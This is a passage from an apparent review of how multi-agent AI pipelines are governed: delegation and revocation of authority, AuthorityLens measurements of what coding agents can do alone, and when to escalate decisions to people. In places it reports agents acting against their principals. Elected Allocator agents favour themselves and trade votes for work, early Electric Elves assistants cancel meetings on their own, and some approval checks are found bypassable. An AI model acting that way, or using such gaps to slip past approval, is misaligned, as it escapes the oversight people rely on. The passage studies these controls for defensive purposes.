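When the Opus inspector worked without the tests, 97 per cent of the rejected models that Tacke and colleagues sampled turned out to be sound. These mistaken rejections did no obvious harm. The inspector added about 25 US cents and one extra round of model training to each run, and the final models remained mostly sound. A creator can respond to a mistaken objection by rewriting its code in another valid form, and the numerical tests don't measure tone, but a writer who receives such an objection can weaken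 a good sentence.

The inspectors had access to the tests but did not always use them. They were told to run a test only when unsure. Kimi tended to run all of them or none. Opus usually ran one or two and was sometimes confidently wrong about a constraint it hadn't tested, which may be why its result did not improve. An insurer that wants its reviewer to verify faults should therefore run the checks automatically.

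### Requiring a verified fault

Agachan and colleagues conclude that letting a manager agent send work back is worthwhile when the manager can verify something, but a liability when it can only offer an opinion. They would let a failed check or a missing section trigger a revision, but not the manager's view of the quality. This rule is an inference, because the manager decided on every send-back in their experiment and they did not compare different triggers. They propose doing so next.

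Some of the manager's send-backs may already have followed the rule. It was instructed to check whether the report had the six required sections, and it could see the results of the critic's claim-checking tool. That tool measured how closely claims resembled text in the listing and reviews, and labelled those with low similarity unverified. A sound conclusion drawn from ten reviews might not closely resemble any of them, and a writer could easily respond to the label by adding "may". In that case the check would have caused some of the hedging. Sorting the recorded send-backs by whether they cited a failed check would show whether this happened.

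Some simple arithmetic helps to show when the rule makes sense. Let *q* be the share of send-backs that identify a real fault, *G* the gain from fixing one, *H* the harm from a needless revision, and *C* the cost of another round. If the worker fixes the real faults, sending work back pays on average when

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*H* + *C*.

Verification helps by raising *q*. For the Opus inspector without the tests, *q* was about 0.03, so the gain from a real fix had to be more than 32 times *H*, the harm from a needless one, even before counting the cost of another round. That may be acceptable for code, where *H* is close to zero. For Kimi with the tests, *q* was 0.80, so the gain only had to exceed a quarter of *H*. The rule is therefore too strict where needless revision is harmless and an undetected fault does serious harm. It looks sensible for written judgements, where revision may soften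 a correct conclusion.

Under the rule, the insurer's reviewer could return a proposal that cites a clause missing from the policy, departs from the price table or fails to mention a document in the file. The last check would catch an assessor that overlooked the plumber's letter, but not one that mentioned the letter without giving it any weight. If the reasoning only seemed thin, the reviewer could not order a revision, but it could comment and let the assessor stand by its proposal, or refer the claim to the human claims manager.

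The insurer could test the rule by running the same old claims through four versions of the pipeline with equal token budgets. In the first, the assessor would make no revisions. In the second, it would receive comments it could decline. In the third, it would have to revise whenever the reviewer ordered it, and in the fourth, only after a failed check. Comparing the second and third versions would isolate the effect of authority, which the laptop experiment could not do. Comparing the third and fourth would test the trigger for compulsory revision. If the insurer has established what it should have paid on those claims, it can count wrong payments instead of having five language models pick the better report.

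## Passing authority down a chain and measuring who holds it

A manager agent can order revisions only because somebody gave it that right. In longer chains, agents also give each other rights, and an insurer can lose track of what each agent may do. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) notes that studies of delegation between agents mostly cover when to hand over a task and to whom, with little on which resources the receiving agent may use.

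Suppose the claims manager asks a coordinator agent to find out why the kitchen pipe burst. The coordinator passes the job to an investigator agent, which asks a plumbing firm's booking agent to arrange an inspection.

| Limit | Manager to coordinator | Coordinator to investigator | Investigator to booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Read, commission reports, book inspections | Read, book inspections | Read, book inspections |
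| Scope | Whole claim file | Photographs, letters and address | Address only |
| Spending limit | 600 euros | 250 euros | 180 euros |
| Expiry | Friday, 17:00 | Wednesday, 17:00 | Tuesday, 17:00 |

### Narrowing the grant

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task. It recommends that each agent pass on only the permissions the sub-task needs, a rule known as attenuation. An outsider who takes control of the booking agent would then get one address and 180 euros, not the whole claim file.

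*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) writes the rule as four conditions on a parent grant *p* and a child grant *c*:

- Permissions(*c*) ⊆ Permissions(*p*)
- Scope(*c*) ⊆ Scope(*p*)
- Budget(*c*) ≤ Remaining budget(*p*)
- Expiry(*c*) ≤ Expiry(*p*)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the child grant is also in the parent's. The third condition uses the remaining budget because the coordinator may already have spent some of its 600 euros. If it gives two investigators 350 euros each, each grant is within the limit, but together they exceed it. The children's budgets must therefore add up to no more than the parent's, and the accounting software must check and deduct each one in a single step. Otherwise, it could approve two simultaneous requests against the same 600 euros.

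Scope is harder to compare than money or time. Reading one claim is clearly narrower than reading every claim, but it is unclear whether "establish the cause of the leak" includes telephoning the plumber who wrote the warning letter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that early proposals agree on preserving the chain, narrowing scope at each step, tying authority to a task and keeping evidence for audits. It cautions that this is an intuition shared by a few sources, and that nobody has settled how to state a task's scope precisely enough for software while keeping it understandable to users.

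Somebody also has to do the narrowing. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding software does it, using the formula

*S*(*p<sub>i</sub>*) = *S*(*p<sub>i−1</sub>*) ⊓ *S*<sub>role</sub>(*p<sub>i</sub>*).

Each participant gets only the authority that falls within both the previous holder's scope and its own role. The booking agent's role covers addresses and appointments, so it gets the address but not the letters, even if the investigator offers both. The software also limits, for example, chain length, irreversible effects and computing cost, and these limits can fall but not rise as the chain gets longer.

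*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a language model chooses the scope of authority and cryptography prevents any later holder from widening it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a credential of this kind that lets each holder add restrictions, such as "read only, this folder only". An agent can still pass on more authority than it should, as long as it has that authority itself.

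A restriction that exists only in the written instructions is less protected. The manager might tell the coordinator not to contact the customer before Thursday, and the coordinator might leave that out of the investigator's brief. *MasDrift* (2026) points out that existing tests mostly check for harm from attackers, harmful inputs or contaminated information, and do not check whether a user's limits still hold after ordinary delegation. It proposes a benchmark to measure this.

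### Revoking the grant

On Monday afternoon the customer withdraws the claim, and the manager revokes the coordinator's authority. The investigator may still be working, and the plumber may already be on the way.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, defines authorisation as ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal, and oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough for the responsible people to interpret it and intervene. Checking authorisation only at the start of a long-running chain is therefore not enough, and a change in permissions has to interrupt work already under way. Stopping the coordinator should also stop the agents it created, and each agent should have a time limit in case the stop signal doesn't reach it. The people in charge need the authority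 to pause work, withdraw tool access and reverse actions that are not yet final.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes software that checks a grant by starting with the agent that wants to act and working back to the original grant. At each step, it checks the signature, whether the grant has been revoked, and whether it is within the parent grant's limits. If any step fails, the whole chain is invalid. The software repeats these checks every time, but it compares each grant with the parent's limits at the time of the hand-over. If the manager only cuts the coordinator's budget to 100 euros, the investigator's 250-euro grant may remain valid until the manager revokes it as well.

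Revocation also takes time to reach agents that are temporarily disconnected. A ten-minute delay may be harmless for reading photographs but far too long for a bank transfer. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes that each grant record the longest acceptable delay, and that high-risk actions use short-lived grants with live checks.

Sometimes the insurer will want to suspend an agent without cancelling its grant. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it can currently use. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that invalidate credentials along the whole chain when an agent's reputation falls suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious. This would limit the damage from a compromised agent, though a false alarm could stop a lot of legitimate work.

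Attenuation does not prevent one agent from using another's authority. The investigator cannot pay anyone, but it might ask an agent that can. Security researchers call the second agent a "confused deputy" if it complies because it assumes someone approved the request. Reid and colleagues think language models are particularly prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. They propose checking before every privileged action that the principal has approved it, even if the agent itself has permission to act.

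### Who answers for the result

If the booking agent sends an unqualified plumber, who floods the flat again, Tomašev and colleagues would hold each party responsible for everything it accepted, including work it passed on. The insurer would claim against the party it engaged, which would then claim against its own subcontractor. Each party would also give whoever engaged it signed evidence that it had checked its subcontractor's work.

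One proposal for long chains is to set "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. An agent has no money to cover damages, so the first option makes sense only if a company stands behind it. The plumbing firm can compensate the insurer, but the insurer's investigating agent can't compensate anyone, so responsibility for that agent has to end with the insurer and a named employee.

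Reid and colleagues similarly want an identifiable party to answer for every agent. This fails in practice when several agents share a login, or when an agent serves several people and the log doesn't record whose request it was carrying out. Even a complete log may show no decisive mistake, because several actions that were each reasonable can together cause harm. The insurer therefore needs to decide who is accountable before anything goes wrong. It can impose this rule on its own agents, but it needs an agreement with the plumbing firm, and an unknown agent on the open internet may have nobody who answers for it.

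These are proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues do not test theirs. The rules for budgets and expiry are simple enough to adopt without much evidence. Reputations and signed attestations are more elaborate, and are harder to justify until someone shows that they prevent losses.

### Permission and good judgement

An agent can have permission to do something it shouldn't. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission to issue refunds up to a set amount. A refund within that limit passes the permission check even if it needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or if the company has suspended refunds that week.

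Their system, AgentBound, sits between the agent and the action. It consults three sources of authority:

- **The delegated authorisation** sets the agent's permissions and spending limit.
- **The owner's "constitution"** contains signed rules about when the agent should act or call a person.
- **The site's action contract** describes what the action does on the receiving system, including its risk and whether anyone can reverse it.

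Each can permit the action, require a review or deny it, and the strictest verdict applies. Suppose the insurer's agent tries to pay 4,000 euros and has a limit of 5,000. The authorisation permits the payment, but the constitution requires a review because the customer changed bank accounts yesterday. AgentBound then holds the payment until the manager approves it. If the limit were 3,000 euros, her approval during the review would not release the payment, because a review cannot enlarge the original grant. She would have to issue a new grant.

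Kaul and colleagues assume that an agent may judge its own compliance badly, so a separate program applies the rules instead of the agent being asked whether the payment is wise. But the program tests only what it was written to test, so a claim file without the plumber's letter could still pass all three checks. Some rules may also depend on the model's confidence, which brings the agent's own judgement back into the decision.

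*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) similarly distinguishes controlling access to data from controlling, at the moment an agent acts, what it infers, which tools it uses and what it does. The timing matters most for agents that run for months. In AgentBound, the owner signs a standing delegation that cannot itself authorise an action. Before each cycle of work, the system uses the standing delegation to create a short-lived one tied to the latest rules. If the insurer tightens its rules on Monday afternoon, an agent that starts a new cycle at midnight will follow the new rules.

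AgentBound also produces a signed receipt for each decision, identifying the exact versions of the grant and rules. An auditor can reapply them and check that the verdict is the same. The receipt is a much better record than a language model's explanation, but it proves only that the program applied the rules correctly. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for the system but have not yet reported results.

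### Measuring who can produce an outcome

A list of grants and checks may still not show clearly who can do what. Chen and colleagues designed AuthorityLens to measure this by outcomes instead of job titles or settings. The analyst lists the outcomes that matter, such as money reaching a client's account, and finds every minimal sufficient coalition for each one. A minimal sufficient coalition is a group of participants that can bring about the outcome together but could not if any member were removed.

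The table uses their example of a bank compensating a client. It shows the three versions they describe and a fourth with a second case handler.

| Arrangement | Minimal sufficient coalitions | System authority | Authority separation | Participants' authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler has no payment access | None | 0 | Undefined | Handler 0 |
| Handler can pay directly | {handler} | 1 | 1 | Handler 1 |
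| Handler requests, reviewer approves | {handler, reviewer} | 1 | 2 | Handler ½, reviewer ½ |
| Two handlers can each pay directly | {first handler}, {second handler} | 1 | 1 | Each handler 1 |

With a longer list, the measures are averages. Let *n* be the number of outcomes on the list and *r* the number that the system can produce. Let *m*(*x*) be the size of the smallest coalition that can produce outcome *x*, and *d*(*p*, *x*) the size of the smallest minimal coalition for *x* that includes participant *p*. Then

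- system authority = *r*/*n*
- authority separation = (1/*r*) ∑ *m*(*x*), summed over the outcomes the system can produce
- authority of participant *p* = (1/*n*) ∑ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*), summed over the whole list.

A participant gets 1 for an outcome it can produce alone, ½ if it needs one other participant, and ⅓ if it needs two. It gets 0 if it belongs to no minimal coalition, so joining a group that could produce the outcome without it earns no credit. Agents may join or leave during a run, so Chen and colleagues count a coalition if it is minimal in any situation that the settings allow.

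They applied the measures to coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes such as reading private files, changing access rights and deploying software. In one setting of OpenAI's Codex, the assistant asks the user to approve certain actions. It could produce 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user's approval, and neither could produce the other two. The assistant's authority was therefore

(318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764.

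The user's was (279/2)/599 = 0.233, and authority separation was (318 + 2 × 279)/597 = 1.467.

Codex's Full Access setting raised the share of outcomes that the assistant could produce alone from 53 per cent to 100 per cent, or all 599. System authority rose only from 0.997 to 1. The setting therefore mostly removed the user's part in decisions and gave the system little new access.

### Results for 13 configurations

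Chen and colleagues tested three settings of Codex, two of OpenCode and eight of Google's Gemini CLI. Two pairs of settings had identical results, so the table covers the 13 settings in 11 rows. "Model review" means a second language model must approve actions.

| Configuration | One participant enough | Two needed | Three needed | Unavailable | System authority | Authority separation | Assistant's authority |
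|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, approval by user or by model | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
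| Gemini, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.692 | 0.603 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.672 | 0.364 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.092 | 0.121 |
| Gemini, Plan with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.947 | 0.071 |

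Gemini's Default, Auto-edit and Yolo settings can all produce the same 552 outcomes. The number that require the user to confirm an action ranges from 473 in Default to seven in Yolo. Adding model review keeps all 552 outcomes available, but nearly all of them then require another participant.

A restriction's name is a poor guide to its effect, as the Plan settings in OpenCode and Gemini show. Plan in OpenCode limits ordinary file editing, but the system could still produce exactly the same outcomes as in Build through other permitted routes. Plan in Gemini removed most of the routes and cut the available outcomes from 552 to 76. A restriction changes what a system can do only if it closes every route to some outcome, and it makes a reviewer necessary only if every remaining route goes through the reviewer.

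Chen and colleagues also distinguish checks on individual requests from limits on what any accepted request can reach. Where only a request check protected an outcome, an approver that seemed necessary sometimes turned out not to be. They reported the weaknesses privately to OpenAI and OpenCode. For the insurer, this finding favours putting the payment limit in the payment code, where it applies to every order, rather than telling each agent not to exceed it.

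### Adding a holder or adding a required participant

In what Chen and colleagues call authority replication, a second agent can act instead of the first, as when either of two handlers can pay the client. In authority separation, the first agent needs the second's help, as when a handler and a reviewer must both act. Authority separation is similar to the rules described earlier that require everyone's approval.

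In Codex, each eligible assistant that the main assistant creates has the same authority as the original (0.764 when some actions need a user's approval, 1 under Full Access). Creating ten assistants adds ten agents that can act, without adding a check on any of them. OpenCode's sub-agent for exploring code can still produce all 537 outcomes available to the main agent. Gemini's investigator agent is much more limited, scoring 0.115 without model review, and Gemini's help agent can produce none of the listed outcomes.

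OpenCode's exploring agent also shows a gap in the formal attenuation rules. A child's grant that equals its parent's satisfies all four conditions because it is no wider. Tomašev and colleagues' stricter rule, that an agent should pass on only the authority the sub-task needs, would exclude it.

Attenuation also makes it hard for a coordinator to create a real second approver. If the insurer's coordinator grants the assessor the right to propose a payment and the reviewer the right to approve it, the coordinator must have held both rights, so it can pay alone unless something else prevents it. The insurer should grant the approval right separately. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend money, similarly sends every review request to the human principal and bars a parent agent from approving its sub-agent's request.

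A reviewer can also come to hold authority. When a language model replaced the user as Codex's approver, it scored 0.457, almost twice the user's score. Besides approving 279 outcomes, it could produce 134 on its own, mostly by reading information. A reviewer needs some access to check the evidence, but the insurer should make sure this access doesn't also let it pay claims.

### Comparison with voting power

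Political scientists and economists have long measured power in committees by which groups of members can win a vote. AuthorityLens starts from similar groups but counts them differently. Suppose the claims manager can pay a claim alone, and the assessor and reviewer can pay it together. The minimal coalitions are then {manager} and {assessor, reviewer}.

*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) explains three of the standard indices. A fourth, Deegan–Packel, divides power equally among the members of each minimal winning coalition. The table shows each index as shares that add up to one.

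| Measure | What it counts | Manager | Assessor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | How often a member turns a losing group into a winning one, over all orders of joining | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf | Winning groups that would lose without the member | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Johnston | The same groups, with one unit of power split among each group's critical members | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
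| Deegan–Packel | Equal shares within each minimal coalition | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| AuthorityLens | The member's largest equal share in any minimal coalition | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The AuthorityLens scores add up to two because they measure what each participant can do, not how participants divide a fixed amount of power. If the insurer appoints a second manager who can also pay alone, the first manager can still do everything she could before. Her AuthorityLens score stays at 1, but her Deegan–Packel share falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

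The difference matters when an insurer wants to prevent wrongful payments. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) measures concentration by adding the squares of the Deegan–Packel shares. In this example, adding the second manager raises the number of people who can make a bad payment alone from one to two, but it lowers concentration from 0.375 to 0.278, which looks like an improvement. The paper does not measure how easily a group can approve proposals, which it leaves to future research. AuthorityLens is better for finding who can act alone, while a power index may be more useful for studying influence within a committee.

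Both approaches can give too much weight to unlikely coalitions. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) criticises the classical indices for assuming that all winning coalitions are equally feasible, and cites work on Germany's parliament that adjusted for parties' left-right positions. AuthorityLens makes no such adjustment, so if the assessor and reviewer could pay a claim together only during a rare system failure, each would still score ½ for that outcome.

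### What an authority score leaves out

Chen and colleagues chose to count the ways an agent could act alone because having even one gives it the power to do so. This suits a security review, but the score doesn't measure how often an agent will act alone or how much harm that could do.

The equal weights can also hide an important control. Suppose the insurer lists 100 outcomes, 99 of them minor and one the transfer of money. An agent that needs approval only for the transfer scores 0.995, while an agent that needs no approval at all scores 1. The framework permits the insurer to give payments more weight, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

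A required reviewer counts in full even if it approves everything. Codex has the same system authority and separation whether the approver is a person or a language model, and the researchers supplied the approvals themselves when testing each route. The scores therefore don't show whether a reviewer would notice a mistake or whether its errors would match the assistant's. (How carefully people review such requests belongs to the next section.)

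AuthorityLens can show where formal authority differs from the power to act, but not who shaped the decision. If the collector hides the plumber's letter, the collector gains real authority over the payment. Yet the manager may still be the only participant needed to make the payment, and so receive a score of 1.

The results are also tied to particular versions of the products. If Chen and colleagues missed a route, the system may be able to do more, or need fewer participants, than they reported. A participant's score could rise or fall, because a new route may give one participant more power and make another unnecessary.

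### An office with and without power

An agent can hold a high office and still have no power to change anything. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tests whether such an office affects the agents around it. The study simulated worlds of six agents that needed energy to keep running. Each agent started with 38 units, used three a day plus a small amount for every model call, and could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Only three puzzles were available each day, so access to work was valuable.

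The agents could send messages, transfer energy and elect a leader. In the Allocator condition, the winner decided who got the puzzles. In the Figurehead condition, the agents held the same election, but the system assigned the puzzles at random. The main experiment used 12 worlds of 25 days each, with three GPT worlds and three DeepSeek worlds in each condition.

Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for the number of tasks each agent had received and one for its current energy. A coefficient of 0 means perfect equality. Inequality was 0.085 higher on average with an Allocator (*p* = 0.025), with increases of 0.122 in the GPT worlds and 0.047 in the DeepSeek worlds. The result only just met the threshold the researchers had set in advance, but it held when they removed any one world.

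Giving the office real power made the agents less equal, mostly in energy, whose coefficient rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for tasks. Allocators also gave themselves work more often. But the distribution of work became more reliable. There were 2.7 fewer days on which work went unassigned, and the longest period an agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

It also changed what candidates offered one another. In the Allocator worlds, candidates made ten specific promises of work and kept four, and there were three exchanges of votes for work. The Figurehead worlds had no such promises or exchanges. AuthorityLens would also distinguish the two offices, because an Allocator belongs to the coalition that gives an agent a puzzle, while a Figurehead is unnecessary for that outcome and would score zero.

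The comparison is good evidence that control over work matters more than the title of leader, at least in this setting. It is weaker evidence about an insurer's coordinator, because the elected agents had a clear reason to favour themselves, while the coordinator does not need to win claims to keep running. A coordinator might still favour one agent because of its instructions or a flaw in how it assigns work, but the experiment didn't test that.

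Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which neutral symbols replaced the political terms but the winner still controlled the work. Agents kept competing for the position, which suggests that the political label was not essential. The wording may have had some effect, though. Promises of work fell from nine in the matched worlds to two, and exchanges of votes for work fell from two to none. With only four worlds, either change could be due to chance.

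In another four worlds, agents still had energy balances but could keep working after running out. They transferred energy only once, compared with 41 times in the matched worlds. Agents still competed for office, and promises of work rose from nine to 36, so control over scarce work remained valuable even when survival was not at stake. The increase in promises came entirely from the DeepSeek worlds, with no change in the GPT worlds.

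## Handing decisions to people while the pipeline runs

An authority score can show that a payment needs the claims manager's approval, but the value of that approval depends on which decisions reach her, how long they wait and how carefully she reads them. Escalation means handing a decision to a person, or to a higher agent, while the pipeline is running. It always takes extra time and work, so the insurer has to decide when the likely benefit is greater.

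### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a human check costs the insurer 20 euros and a wrong payment costs 4,000. If the claims manager catches every error, a check saves 4,000 euros multiplied by the chance that the payment is wrong. It pays for itself once that chance exceeds 0.5 per cent. If she catches only 60 per cent of errors, the threshold rises to about 0.83 per cent. In general, the insurer should escalate when

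*phL* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of an error, *h* is the share of errors she catches, *L* is the loss from an error and *C* is the cost of a check.

If she also wrongly refuses one valid claim in a hundred, at a cost of 2,000 euros each, the threshold roughly doubles. Waiting also raises the threshold. The table assumes that each hour of delay costs 5 euros in hotel bills and complaints.

| Situation | Escalate when the chance of error exceeds |
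|---|---|
| She catches every error | 0.50% |
| She catches 60% of errors | 0.83% |
| The same, and she wrongly refuses 1% of valid claims | 1.65% |
| She catches 60%, and claims wait four hours | 1.67% |
| She catches 60%, and claims wait sixteen hours | 4.17% |

The manager's time is limited too. Suppose she can check five claims an hour, or 40 a day, and 100 of the day's 700 claims exceed the threshold. She should check the 40 with the largest expected savings, which may not be the 40 most likely to be wrong. Checking a 40,000-euro claim with a 1 per cent chance of error saves 240 euros on average, while checking a 4,000-euro claim with a 5 per cent chance saves 120. If the fortieth claim on her list saves 120 euros, the effective threshold for a 4,000-euro claim is a 5 per cent chance of error, and the insurer would save money by hiring a second reviewer.

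Filling every minute of her day would also be a mistake. In the simplest queueing model, where claims arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the average claim takes 1/(5 − *n*) hours to get through when *n* arrive per hour. That is one hour at four claims an hour, but ten hours at 4.9. The last few escalations slow down all the others, and the insurer should include that delay in the cost of escalating them.

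### Finding the doubtful cases

These thresholds are useless unless the insurer can tell which payments are likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, test whether an agent's own stated confidence is good enough for this. The agent finishes every case, and the system accepts results at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. If it accepts a share *s* of cases, *a* is the agent's accuracy on those, and *a<sub>h</sub>* is the person's accuracy on the rest, overall accuracy is

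*R* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*a<sub>h</sub>*.

Analysts use one set of cases to find the threshold that costs the least to run while meeting a target, then test it, unchanged, on held-back cases. The threshold passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its result on those cases is above the target.

Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5 per cent. To reach a target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. The most likely reason is that Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. At 20 euros a check, the difference would cost the insurer 1,920 euros per thousand claims.

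The comparison assumes a certain level of reviewer performance, so the method can also give the lowest accuracy reviewers need for the system to pass. Suppose the insurer accepts 90 per cent of claims automatically, gets 99 per cent of those right and wants 98.5 per cent overall. Leaving statistical uncertainty aside, the manager must then be right on 94 per cent of the claims she receives. That may be difficult, because claims that are hard for the agent may well be hard for her too.

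A confidence threshold also ignores how good the person is on the particular case. Learning to defer, one of the ideas that Chatrath and colleagues build on, compares the two. A model learns from past cases for which the records hold both the person's decision and the right answer. If any wrong decision costs *L*, it should pass a case on when

P(person is right) − P(agent is right) > *C*/*L*.

With the insurer's figures, the manager's advantage has to exceed half a percentage point. The agent should keep claims written in Portuguese, despite its doubts, if it is right on 90 per cent of them and she is right on 70 per cent. Subsidence claims should go to her if she is right on 99.5 per cent of them and the agent is right on 97 per cent.

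The records are hard to get. If the manager has only seen claims that somebody chose to escalate, her past decisions are weak evidence of how she would handle the rest. The comparison also goes out of date when the insurer replaces the agent or the manager.

### When nobody answers

The manager may be at lunch when a claim reaches her. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a similar problem in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California. In an early version, an assistant that had learned to ask its user waited indefinitely for an answer while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then let assistants act alone after five minutes. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting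 when the time ran out, and another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Their solution was the transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of hand-overs and changes to the schedule. H(5)A means the agent asks the human, waits five minutes and then decides. HDA adds D, a step that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. For the insurer, D could be a 500-euro advance for a hotel while the rest of the claim is pending.

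The value of asking a person and waiting for an answer is

∫ *P*(*t*)[*Q*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*,

where *P*(*t*) describes how likely she is to answer at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the value of her decision and *W*(*t*) is the cost of having waited that long.

Suppose the manager's decision is worth 40 euros more than the assessor agent's, and waiting costs 10 euros an hour. If she takes two hours to answer on average, waiting costs 20 euros and is worthwhile. If she takes ten, it costs 100 euros and the agent should decide at once. As long as the hourly cost and her chance of answering in any given hour stay the same, the expected remaining wait is no longer after an hour of silence than it was at the start, so the agent has no reason to take the decision back after a fixed time. Scerri and colleagues derive a similar result. A deadline makes sense when the cost or her chance of answering changes,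 for example because water starts coming through the ceiling of the flat below or she goes home at five.

In their own setting, the penalty for waiting rose quickly once people had gathered in a room. For a small meeting with the user in the office, their model gave a value of 14.8 to acting alone, −277 to asking and waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 to asking and then acting if no answer came. The assistant's plan asked the user most often when the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting was moderate. It asked less often at low penalties because its mistakes did little harm, and at high penalties because it could not risk an unanswered question.

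About ten people used Electric Elves from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. The assistants never repeated the serious mistakes of the early version. The system's own developers ran the trial, but unlike most research on this subject, it lasted months and involved real meetings.

The method needs estimates of how good each decision-maker is, how quickly each answers, how much harm waiting does and how much benefit a delay brings. Response times ranged from five minutes at a desk to an hour by handheld device. The system assumed that any user who answered was right. Mirsky and colleagues think similar strategies could govern today's agents, provided that the models also cover permissions, irreversible actions and uncertain results from tools.

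### Changing the arrangement itself

The best arrangement may change with conditions. Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, studied three simulated ships whose agents chose radar frequencies to avoid interfering with one another. The agents could each decide alone, follow one commander, vote, or use either of two mixed arrangements.

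Martin and Barber ran all five arrangements 200 times in each of 72 situations, which differed in factors such as whether the agents could communicate and how far apart the ships were. Deciding alone was best in 44 per cent of situations, voting in 13 per cent and a single commander in 4 per cent. In another 13 per cent, the best arrangement was for one agent to command a second while the third decided alone. In the remaining 26 per cent, no single arrangement was best.

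In each of 20 longer scenarios where conditions kept changing, agents that switched arrangements to suit the conditions had less interference than agents with any fixed arrangement or agents that switched at random.

This is close to the best case for adapting, because the agents had equal abilities, no people took part, and the agents could look up how each arrangement had performed in each situation. Martin and Barber report that simple rules gave similar results. An insurer might want to adapt after a storm, when 3,000 claims arrive in a day, by letting the reviewer agent settle small claims until the backlog clears. But it can't observe its managers in 200 storms to find out which arrangement works. It would also need a rule for ending the emergency arrangement, or capability-driven drift could make it permanent.

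Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, adjusts authority by degrees. His policy carries out a blend of two recommendations,

α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation),

where the reference comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently. If the assessor agent proposes 4,000 euros, the price table gives 3,000 and α is 0.25, the insurer pays 3,250. This suits payments and investments, but it can't settle whether the policy covers the leak, because there is nothing halfway between yes and no.

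Dixon's policy keeps a set of probabilities for hidden conditions, such as a rising or falling market, and updates them by Bayes' rule as the AI supplies evidence. It then calculates

Belief-at-Risk = *H*(1 + *D*)*C*.

Here *H* measures how uncertain the beliefs are, *D* how sharply they have just changed and *C* the loss expected under them. A higher result counts more heavily against giving the AI authority. The policy sets α by weighing this result against expected returns and other costs, including the effects on later decisions. To use the policy, an organisation needs a trusted reference process, a list of possible conditions, the chances of moving between them, the loss in each and a weight for every penalty.

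Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones in simulated markets. It scored best when the AI was unstable, improving or good, while a rule that shrinks quickly towards the reference process did slightly better when the AI was always poor. But the score measured much the same objective that the policy is built to maximise, which gave the policy a considerable advantage. On risk-adjusted investment returns, the policy only tied with a plain confidence threshold in average rank.

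Another set of simulations shows the trade-off more clearly. With a fragile AI that failed, the largest fall in the portfolio's value averaged 12.5 per cent under the policy and 34.8 per cent when the AI had full control. Ignoring the AI altogether would have limited the fall to 11.8 per cent. With a perfect AI, the policy's caution cut annual growth from 8.9 to 6.1 per cent, still better than the 4.7 per cent from the reference process.

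Unlike the threshold in the clinical audits, Dixon's policy gives no weight to the AI's stated confidence, which is sensible if that confidence is unreliable. But the AI also supplies the probabilities used to update the policy's beliefs, so an overconfident AI can still distort those beliefs.

| Method | What it settles | What the designer must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Which finished cases go to a person | Right answers for a representative sample, the reviewers' accuracy and the cost of review |
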